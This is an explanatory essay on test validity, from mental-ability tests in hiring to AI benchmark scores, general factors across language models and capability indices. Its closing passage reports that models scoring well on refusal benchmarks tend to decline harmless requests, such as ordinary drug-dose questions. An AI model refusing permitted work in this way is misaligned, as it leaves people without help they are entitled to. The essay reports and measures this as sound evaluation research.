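Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the original technical reports. They found 467 reports covering 630 samples and estimated somewhat lower validities than the Hunters had. Since most of the underlying studies were the same, their analysis is more a recalculation than an independent confirmation.

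Validity rose with the complexity of the job. Salgado and Moscoso sorted jobs by how workers deal with data and equipment, and estimated validities of 0.50 for complex jobs, 0.44 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.32 for simple ones. This fits the idea that complex work depends more on g, but it fits Thomson's model equally well if complex work draws on more elements. Either way, an employer who hasn't decided which job to give a recruit doesn't know how useful the recruit's score will be.

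Validity also depended on how performance was measured. For jobs of medium complexity, it was 0.55 when workers carried out a sample of the work under test conditions, 0.44 when supervisors rated them, and 0.37 when performance was measured by how much they produced. Although the test is not tied to a particular job, someone still has to decide what counts as doing a job well.

These results also test the indifference of the indicator. The Hunters had used a longer measure that added a computation test and counted vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning twice. Among jobs of medium complexity, this longer measure predicted supervisors' ratings slightly less well than the simpler one (0.41 against 0.44). The gap was wider for production records (0.28 against 0.37), though that comparison included only 357 workers.

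### The dispute over corrections

All these validities are much higher than the correlations in the data. For jobs of medium complexity, general learning ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, and two corrections raised this to 0.44.

One correction adjusts for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, which lowers the correlation between test scores and ratings, so psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, give 0.24 as the current estimate of the observed correlation across studies. With a reliability of 0.60, the value Hunter assumed, the corrected correlation is 0.31.

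The more controversial correction is for *range restriction*. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, but can only observe the performance of those it hired. If their scores are more alike than the applicants' scores, the correlation among them will be too low, for the same reason that the two tests above correlated less in the group with a narrow spread. When employers select on the test itself, the standard correction is

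$$r_c = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\left(1/u^2 - 1\right)}}$$

where r is the correlation among employees, r_c is the estimate for applicants, and u is the standard deviation of employees' scores divided by that of applicants' scores. For the Employment Service studies, Hunter put u at 0.67. Salgado and Moscoso found 0.77 for the same measure, and a study by Christopher Berry and colleagues implies 0.88. The choice makes a large difference to a correlation of 0.31.

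| Estimate of u | Source | 0.31 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No restriction | 0.31 |
| 0.88 | Berry and colleagues | 0.35 |
| 0.77 | Salgado and Moscoso | 0.39 |
| 0.67 | Hunter | 0.44 |

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that psychologists had been correcting far too much for the narrower range of test scores among people already hired, and lowered the estimated validity of cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Most of the studies were *concurrent*, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually hired these people by some other method, which would narrow the range of test scores substantially only if it correlated strongly with the test. If a firm hires the best tenth of applicants in an interview that correlates 0.3 with the test, the standard deviation of test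 scores among those hired is still about 96% of the applicants', so there is little to correct. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommended no correction in concurrent studies without credible evidence about the applicants.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge this reasoning. Other critics object that 0.31 ignores the complexity of jobs and that supervisors' ratings may miss what workers know, which could justify a higher figure for some jobs or measures. But leaving out a correction because nobody knows the applicants' range doesn't show that the range was unrestricted, so 0.31 may be too low even as an average. The old figure of 0.51 may be too high, because it assumes more restriction than later estimates support.

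The older studies may also be a poor guide to present-day work. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The observed correlations varied by more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If they follow a bell curve, the correlation is below 0.05 in about one setting in ten, before any correction.

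### When narrower abilities predict better

To test whether an employer could ignore everything in a test-taker's profile except g, researchers have usually measured how much of job performance g explains and then how much specific abilities add. Kell and Lang describe an analysis of a German test battery in which g explained 19% of the differences in performance and seven specific abilities added only 4.4%. But this procedure attributes to g everything that g and the specific abilities jointly explain. Suppose the seven abilities would explain 22% on their own. If we entered them first, g would add only 1.4% to reach the same total of 23.4%.

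Another method, *relative importance analysis*, divides the shared part among the predictors. It ranked verbal comprehension above g in the German data. It also ranked spatial ability above g for two of three measures of performance in a study of 4,039 American soldiers in nine jobs. Kell and Lang don't consider either method more correct, because the methods divide credit based on different assumptions. The employer's prediction is equally accurate whichever predictor gets the credit.

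In *The Role of General and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Performance of Three Occupations*, ALMamari and Traynor (2021) used a model that separates g from five specific abilities. They applied it to US Air Force trainees for three jobs. The trainees had all taken much the same entrance tests. The figures are standardised effects on performance in training.

| Trainees | Number | Effect of g | Significant specific abilities |
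|---|---|---|---|
| Navigators | 957 | 0.42 | None |
| Pilots | 1,867 | 0.11 | Aviation knowledge (0.29) |
| Air battle managers | 680 | 0.10 (not significant) | Quantitative (0.32), aviation knowledge (0.31), verbal (0.24) |

If the air force had selected everyone on g alone, it would have predicted navigators' results fairly well and the others' badly. The comparison is imperfect, however, because air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, were scored on written tests, while pilots and navigators were scored largely on practical work. The air force had also selected all the trainees on these same aptitude tests, and ALMamari and Traynor did not correct for range restriction, so g may well have a larger effect among applicants. Aviation knowledge could partly measure interest in flying, since people who want to fly tend to read about it.

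Matching abilities to jobs doesn't always help much. Kato and Scherbaum studied 23,994 workers in 80 jobs and measured "tilt", the difference between a person's scores on two abilities. As they expected, people tended to do better when their tilt suited the job, in 27 of 36 combinations of tilt and job. But adding tilt to g improved the prediction by only 0.007 on average.

### What a validity of 0.31 predicts

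Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. With a validity of 0.31, someone who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant can expect to perform 0.31 standard deviations above average. The score accounts for about 10% of the differences in performance. The other 90% comes from everything else, including effort, experience, other abilities and luck.

| Validity | Differences in performance explained | Chance that an above-average scorer performs above average |
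|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

This is weak evidence about one applicant. Even someone one standard deviation above average on the test has a 37% chance of performing below average in the job. It is much more useful to an employer who hires many people. If a firm hires the top tenth on the test, its recruits will perform about 0.54 standard deviations better on average than recruits picked at random, as long as the validity of 0.31 applies to its jobs.

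The firm can't tell from this figure whether a particular recruit will be able to do the work. A correlation describes how people perform relative to one another, so it could be 0.31 whether every applicant could land an aircraft or none could. The figure is also an average over jobs that existed when researchers collected their data. An employer who applies it to a new kind of work assumes that the new job resembles those jobs. Similarly, someone who uses the batteries to measure g assumes that other mental tasks resemble the ones in the tests.

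An employer who knows the job can often predict performance better. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, an article from the US research organisation HumRRO, reports that the 2022 revision put the validity of job knowledge tests at 0.40 and of work samples at 0.33. But nobody can write a job knowledge test until the job is chosen. An army that recruits school leavers and assigns them to trades later has to begin with the more general test, and can add specific ones once it has a trade in mind.

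## What does construct validity require when the use of a score is undecided?

The employers in the hiring studies could check a test by comparing its scores with people's later work, but a developer can't do this for a model whose uses nobody has chosen. The developer can instead argue that the score measures a construct, such as reasoning, that many kinds of work require. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports that interpretation of the score. Psychologists have proposed three main accounts of what the evidence should be, and some require an examiner to say much more about the later use than others do.

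### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for examiners who have no single outcome that defines what they want to measure. They noted that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in "diverse or even unique situations" where nobody has tried the test.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. In an invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition,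 scores should have correlated with career aims, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

Correlations can also put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable differences in scores (0.40 squared) have nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity is 36% (0.60 squared). That share is then between 36% and 84%.

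A network can extend to cases that a test's designers never considered. Psychologists developed one scale of a personality questionnaire with hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone later scored unusually high on it, and so did professional actors. According to Cronbach and Meehl, clinicians who know the scale readily predict both results. Cronbach and Meehl do not report how often these clinicians predict wrongly, so we can't tell from the example how reliable such predictions are.

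An examiner who follows this account doesn't have to name a job, but she does need laws that link the construct to observable behaviour. She can use a score to make predictions only about tasks those laws cover. For example, if good working memory helps people follow long instructions, she can use a memory score to predict how well someone will follow long instructions in any job, including one that doesn't exist yet.

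Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that hardly any term in psychology has a network definite enough to identify it. In Cronbach and Meehl's own example, one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence may convince one but not the other that a test measures aggressiveness. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to specify a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

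Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the networks of their time were vague. But they thought that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has, and that research can make it more definite. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give a language model more tests. More data would fill in a thin network but not settle every dispute about meaning, because one cause and thousands of causes can produce identical correlations, as the debate over g showed.

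### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom and his co-authors define validity without the network. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard whether a baker or a nurse uses it. The examiner doesn't have to name a use, so the account seems well suited to cases where the use is undecided. But she does have to find out how the attribute produces the scores, and she can't learn that from correlations with other attributes. One way is to watch people work through the test, which Cronbach and Meehl had also recommended. They cite a navy aptitude test that turned out to depend on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

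It can be very hard to show that the attribute exists. If Thomson was right that g is only the overlap among thousands of independent elements, then no single general attribute causes the scores. By this standard, a test of g doesn't measure such an attribute, even though it predicts job performance just as well. Freiesleben finds it similarly unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

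Defenders of the causal account could answer that researchers can look inside a model for the mechanism, but Freiesleben notes that researchers have so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Defenders could also accept the consequence that nobody has measured reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for predicting what a model will do. But an examiner loses little by accepting this consequence, since she can report a successful prediction without calling it a measurement.

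Even if spatial ability is a real attribute, an examiner with a valid measure of it doesn't know how much driving a lorry depends on it. She can measure spatial ability without a target task, but she needs one to predict anything from the score.

### An interpretation for a stated use

To judge validity, the measurement researchers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked whether evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which American educational and psychological associations publish jointly, define validity in similar terms. On this view, a test by itself is neither valid nor invalid. In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) contrasts Messick's position that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from scores with Borsboom's position that it is a property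 of the instrument.

Kane breaks the argument for using a score in a particular way into a sequence of inferences, each with its own assumptions. For the typing test, someone infers from one five-minute sample how fast the applicant types other texts of the same kind, then how fast she would type the agency's letters, and finally whether to hire her. Each inference needs its own evidence, and more ambitious inferences need more evidence.

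When the use of a score is undecided, an examiner can still validate a limited claim about it. She can validate the inference from the score to performance on other texts of the same kind before anyone has chosen a job, and leave the remaining steps of validation to the employer. If there is a list of possible jobs, as in the armed forces, she can treat each cluster of jobs as a separate use.

Borsboom and others object that Messick makes validity too broad by including the social consequences of using a test. If a firm uses a typing test to reject applicants for a job that involves no typing, it treats them unfairly, but the test may still measure typing well. Freiesleben adds that Messick's account offers little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning means. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network, so his sequence can include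 one wherever such a construct is used. On consequences, his approach at least requires the employer to justify the step from a score to a decision, which matters to the applicants it rejects.

### How far a sample of tasks reaches

The step from the tasks in a test to other tasks of the same kind is the easiest to quantify. Cronbach and others developed *generalizability theory* for this purpose in the 1960s and 1970s. The examiner declares a *universe*, the set of observations she would accept as interchangeable, and treats the tasks in the test as a random sample from it. She then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. If everyone does the same n tasks, the coefficient is

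$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2/n}$$

where σ²ₚ is the variance between people in their averages over the whole universe. The person-by-task variance, σ²ₚₜ, reflects how much people's relative standing changes from one task to another, together with random error. The coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between people's averages on two random sets of n tasks.

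Suppose the person variance is 0.04 and the person-by-task variance is 0.12. With four tasks the coefficient is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.03), or 0.57. With twelve it rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80, because each person's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks cancel out more when averaged over more tasks.

This improvement applies only to tasks from the same universe. Suppose the test consists of typing letters, but the employer later needs someone to type tables. If people's true averages on letters and tables correlate at 0.5, the test's correlation with true skill at tables is 0.5 times the square root of the coefficient.

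| Letters in the test | Coefficient for letters | Correlation with true skill at tables |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

More letters can't raise the correlation above 0.5, and the examiner can't estimate that limit from her data because nobody in her study typed a table.

The examiner can plan for this by declaring a broader universe and sampling kinds of task as well as individual tasks. Suppose that many kinds of typing might come up, and that true skill at any two of them correlates 0.5. Half of the person variance of 0.04 is then common to all kinds, and half is specific to each kind. For the broad universe, twelve tasks of a single kind give a coefficient of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01), or 0.40. Three tasks of each of four kinds, still twelve in all, give 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.01), or 0.57. Reynolds (2026),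 in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts such widening of a study as a legitimate bridge between two sets of tasks. But the four kinds have to be a fair sample of the kinds that might come up, so the examiner still has to describe what those are.

### What benchmark designers report

Designers of AI benchmarks often do not draw their questions from a defined universe. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept 445 benchmarks and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

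| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions because they were readily available | 39.3% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Sampled at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

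Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested terms, such as "harmlessness". About 59% of the benchmarks, including those with no definition, lacked an agreed account of what they measured. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The way designers choose questions limits what a score can predict. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. People can also read more into a score than the questions test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, generally valid for measuring performance at grade-school mathematics, but they find it less clear what its scores show about logical reasoning.

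These percentages are approximate. A single reviewer assessed most of the articles, and when two reviewers assessed the same 46, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It recorded whether designers offered evidence of validity, not whether their benchmarks are valid, and a benchmark may measure something well even if its designers offered no such evidence. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, therefore go too far when they infer that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

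### A network for "reasoning"

Freiesleben argues that claims about a model's capabilities need a nomological network, and that researchers should draw it up before they write any questions. For reasoning, he suggests starting with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used version of psychologists' hierarchy with g at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task that the theory classes as reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. The model's reasoning score would be a weighted average of the results. Researchers would then test the network's predictions across many models, for example that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

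If a prediction fails, either a benchmark or the theory could be at fault, and the data alone do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. Researchers who do the same risk keeping a theory of human abilities even when the evidence suggests it doesn't fit language models. He accepts that the network for models may eventually differ from the human one, but wants to start from the human theory because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

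Agreement with the network is not enough either. Reynolds cites a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another much as theory predicts (for example, 0.47 between sexism and racism). But the models' ranking on the questionnaires did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings were negatively correlated. A network that connects questionnaires only with other questionnaires can therefore look sound and still lead to wrong predictions about behaviour.

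### Why supported steps may not form a chain

Reynolds asks whether a result supports one particular extension to unobserved cases, setting aside what "reasoning" means. The term for this, *projectibility*, comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one extension. A model that answers questions about supplied legal texts may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the text, and testing it on more questions of the same type wouldn't show which.

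To make an extension testable, an examiner describes both the test and the target, specifying the system, cases, operating conditions, outcome and period for each. Evidence for the extension then applies only to that target and a declared use.

Getting from a benchmark to a decision usually takes several such steps, and good evidence for each doesn't guarantee that they connect. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model correctly answers 90% of questions about supplied legal texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Both percentages could be correct and a fifth of the memos the lawyers approve could still be defective, because the tool might miss a controlling case on 20% of requests without inventing anything. The benchmark doesn't test searching, and the lawyers check only the citations that appear in the drafts.

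Legal publishers advertised research tools as free of "hallucinations", or false statements, saying that the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when two studies match under all five headings. Suppose a system with a low benchmark score produces 90 defective drafts in 1,000, and one with a high score produces 10. Reviewers catch 90 of these 100 defective drafts. Applying that 90% rate to each system, we predict that they miss 9 from the low scorer and 1 from the high scorer. But the high scorer's defects may mostly be missing cases, which are hard to notice. If reviewers catch only 4 of its 10 defective drafts and 86 of the other system's 90, they miss 6 from the high scorer and 4 from the low scorer.

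Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes multiplying the shares of valid signal that survive each stage of an agent evaluation. If 70% survives the choice of tasks, 80% the use of simulated users and 75% the scoring, at most 42% is left. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and the legal memos show why it can't be more than that, since multiplying 90% by 99% would not reveal the missing cases.

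Reynolds agrees that Kane's framework can already represent the assumptions that connect two steps, but adds a procedure for finding those assumptions when different people have run the studies. There is also a risk that an evaluator will narrow a failed claim until it passes. Reynolds asks evaluators to declare the claim before they see the results, which limits this but doesn't prevent it.

A developer that doesn't know how people will use its model can still keep the result for each question, so that later users can pick out the questions that resemble their own work. An average discards this information. If a change to a model's instructions raises its scores on half the questions by 0.20 and lowers them on the other half by 0.20, the average stays the same. A firm whose work resembles the second half couldn't tell from the average that the model now scores lower on the questions relevant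 to it.

### One claim in three versions

Someone who says that "the system reasons well" names no tasks, conditions or standard, so no result could prove the claim wrong.

A developer can make a more definite claim even if the later use is undecided. For example, it could claim that the system, working without tools, will correctly answer at least 80% of new questions that examiners write under published rules, with equal numbers from six listed kinds of reasoning. Anyone can test this by writing new questions under the same rules. The developer has defined a universe of questions and given each kind a weight, but has made no claim about how well the system would do any job.

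In Reynolds's main example, a law firm that has chosen the job for a research tool can make a claim about its own work. The firm uses a fixed version of the tool to draft memos on whether termination clauses are enforceable in Ontario, and its lawyers review each memo by a written procedure. The firm claims that fewer than 3% of the final memos will contain a faulty citation or omit a controlling case. In Reynolds's invented results, blind scorers find one defective memo in 200. The upper 95% confidence limit on the defect rate is then 2.35%, which supports the claim. The same tool fails on requests about notice periods, with 18 defective memos in 200. If the firm updates the tool, it has to test again, because none of these memos came from the new version.

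## Do AI benchmark scores carry over to tasks not yet chosen?

A law firm that has chosen a job for an AI tool can test the tool on that job, but a developer that has only benchmark scores must judge what they imply for work nobody has specified. Researchers have repeatedly found a general factor in AI models' scores, like the one in human test scores, meaning that models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. How useful this factor is for predicting performance on a task outside the benchmarks depends on what produced it and on whether anyone can tell in advance how hard the task will be.

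### One factor in the scores of many models

In 2024 David Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73 (Zhu, *One Capability or Many?*, 2026), and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the scores resembled crystallised ability and gave little evidence of fluid ability.

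Two later analyses found an even larger share. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Nineteen models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variance, accounted for 90%. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

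These percentages are not directly comparable, because the share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree. If K tests all correlate r with one another, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since 2024, as developers began building models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. But four models are too few to show a decline, because even if their scores were random, the first component would account for at least half of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically. When he added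 models to the sample one at a time, the first component's share on these four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

His other evidence of specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what remains of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among the five core benchmarks were then negative, and the average was −0.24. The method alone would produce an average close to this. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own level on one benchmark must be below it on others. Five remainders that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science, and school mathematics 0.53 with programming. This tentatively suggests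 two narrower groups of skills, but the sample had only 19 models.

### Why models are not a sample like people

Developers release AI models in sequence, and each new model is supposed to improve on earlier ones, whereas a psychologist who tests 500 adults can treat them as separate draws from a population that changes slowly. Improvement across releases can create a general factor by itself. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 40% on two benchmarks, while the other half are new and average 80% on both. Within each half, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and results on one benchmark are unrelated to results on the other. Across the whole sample, the two benchmarks correlate 0.80, but a buyer choosing between two new models could not use their scores on one benchmark to predict which would do better on the other.

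Release dates explain part of the real factor. After Krakauer removed a steady trend over time from each core benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment to a larger set of recent models, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for the fall included zero. Much of the factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age. The part that disappears reflects real improvement, since newer models are better at many things. The adjusted figures are therefore useful for choosing between models of similar age, and the unadjusted figures for deciding whether to replace an old model.

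Models also resemble one another for reasons that have no close parallel among people. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and leaderboards often list the same model several times under different settings. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. This tuning could raise scores on a group of benchmarks together and strengthen the apparent general factor, without helping on a task the developer had not thought of.

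Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores often just stand in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to Zhu, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance in Kearns's data and followed parameter count. Adjusting every score for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

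Kearns compares two ways of inferring capabilities from benchmark scores. Factor models, from psychology, allow for measurement error but ignore the size of the language model. "Observational scaling laws", from computer science, reduce many benchmark scores to a few components and use these to predict results on further tasks. They build on the finding that language models improve in a regular way with size, data and computation, but they don't allow for measurement error. If a benchmark's answer key contains wrong answers, they may treat a model's agreement with those answers as part of its capability. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some error. This model fitted the data better than factor models did on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted results on left-out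 benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

A factor that mostly reflects model size can still predict success on a new task if larger models do better on that task too, but a buyer could then use the parameter count instead of the test. To choose between two models of the same size, the buyer needs the part of the scores that size does not explain, which Kearns tries to isolate. Developers usually don't publish parameter counts for the most advanced models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead.

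Researchers also disagree about how many factors accompany the general one. Zhu cites an analysis of 29 models that found three factors and one of 60 models that found eight, and attributes such differences partly to the rules researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors. Zhou and colleagues, writing as the ADeLe Team (named after their own method), give another reason. Factor analysis misses capabilities that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, just as it misses abilities that all people share, but among models the set of shared capabilities changes within months.

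### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI turns the general factor into a practical scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The version that Zhu cites combines 38 benchmarks and 179 models. As the ADeLe Team describes it, Epoch applied item response theory, which psychologists use to place test-takers and questions on a common scale. In a standard version of the theory, the expected score is

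$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the capability of the model, b the difficulty of the benchmark, and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

The advantage is that models don't have to take the same tests. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and a is 1 for both. A model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 73% gets a capability of 1, as does a model that took only the hard one and scored 27%. Scores from other models that took both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is.

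Placing models on a single scale assumes that they differ in only one way that matters. If one model has a higher θ than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every benchmark, including benchmarks nobody has written yet. It also predicts that two models with the same index will do equally well at everything, so a buyer can't tell from the index that one is better at programming and the other at chemistry.

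The index also can't predict a success rate on a new task without an estimate of the task's difficulty, which Epoch derives from the scores of models that have already taken the test. For an unchosen task, it therefore gives an expected ranking of models but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. The ADeLe Team, whose method competes with the index, adds that the scale can shift whenever Epoch includes new models or benchmarks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set a fixed pass mark, but not for a buyer comparing two models within one edition of the index.

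### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu tested how much such a single scale misses, using the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work, as GDPval does, or jobs that require several steps with software tools. The other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Results on all twelve were available for 96 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as its level of reasoning effort. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and reported the ones that failed.

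The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Analysts usually keep a second factor only if it captures more variance than a second factor in random data would. That threshold was 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark, and the second factor reached 0.91. By this rule, the economic benchmarks measured nothing distinct from the rest.

Zhu predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. One set of predictions used only the average of the eleven, which is similar to a single index, and another used three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the differences in economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, using three factors instead of the average reduces the typical error from about 7.1 points to 6.5.

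This gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, and it was nearly the same when Zhu counted each underlying model only once. It was statistically clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The gain appeared with methods that add up weighted predictors but reversed with methods that split the data into branches, which predicted less accurately overall. The three factors improved predictions even more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks, so the information lost in the single average is not specific to economic work.

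Zhu concludes that researchers should report both kinds of test, because a group of benchmarks can fail the structural test and still contain information that a single index misses. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large to count in the structural test, but even a slight improvement in prediction can be detectable.

Neither test fully reproduces a situation in which the task has not been chosen. Zhu predicted models' held-out scores on the target benchmark, but the method had first learned from the scores of about 77 other configurations on that same benchmark. The results therefore show how well a buyer could predict a new model's score on an existing benchmark. An entirely new job would have no earlier results to learn from. The other three economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been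 a stricter test.

### Benchmarks with the same label

A buyer with a new task might choose benchmarks by name, such as reasoning benchmarks for a task that requires reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether the names support this, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They borrowed two ideas from psychology. *Convergent* evidence is that tests of the same concept agree with one another, and *discriminant* evidence is that they agree less with tests of other concepts. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models hardly differed on them or because answer-format problems distorted the rankings.

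Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly, but, except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as closely. Results on single questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right, first using a separate ability for each of two benchmarks and then a single ability shared by both. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by only 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge.

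Part of this similarity comes from the general factor, which Desai and colleagues did not remove before comparing the labels. If newer and larger models are better at both reasoning and knowledge, scores on the two will rise together even if they are separate abilities. The study shows that a buyer who picks a model by its rank on reasoning benchmarks would often have made much the same choice from knowledge benchmarks, but it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability.

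Many safety benchmarks did not even converge, and rankings on two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusal, were sometimes unrelated or inversely related. The benchmarks may be faulty, or the concept may cover several traits that don't occur together. The clearest distinction was between refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise it for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, and treating the two as separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062. A hospital that chose a model for its high refusal score might get one that won't answer ordinary questions about drug doses.

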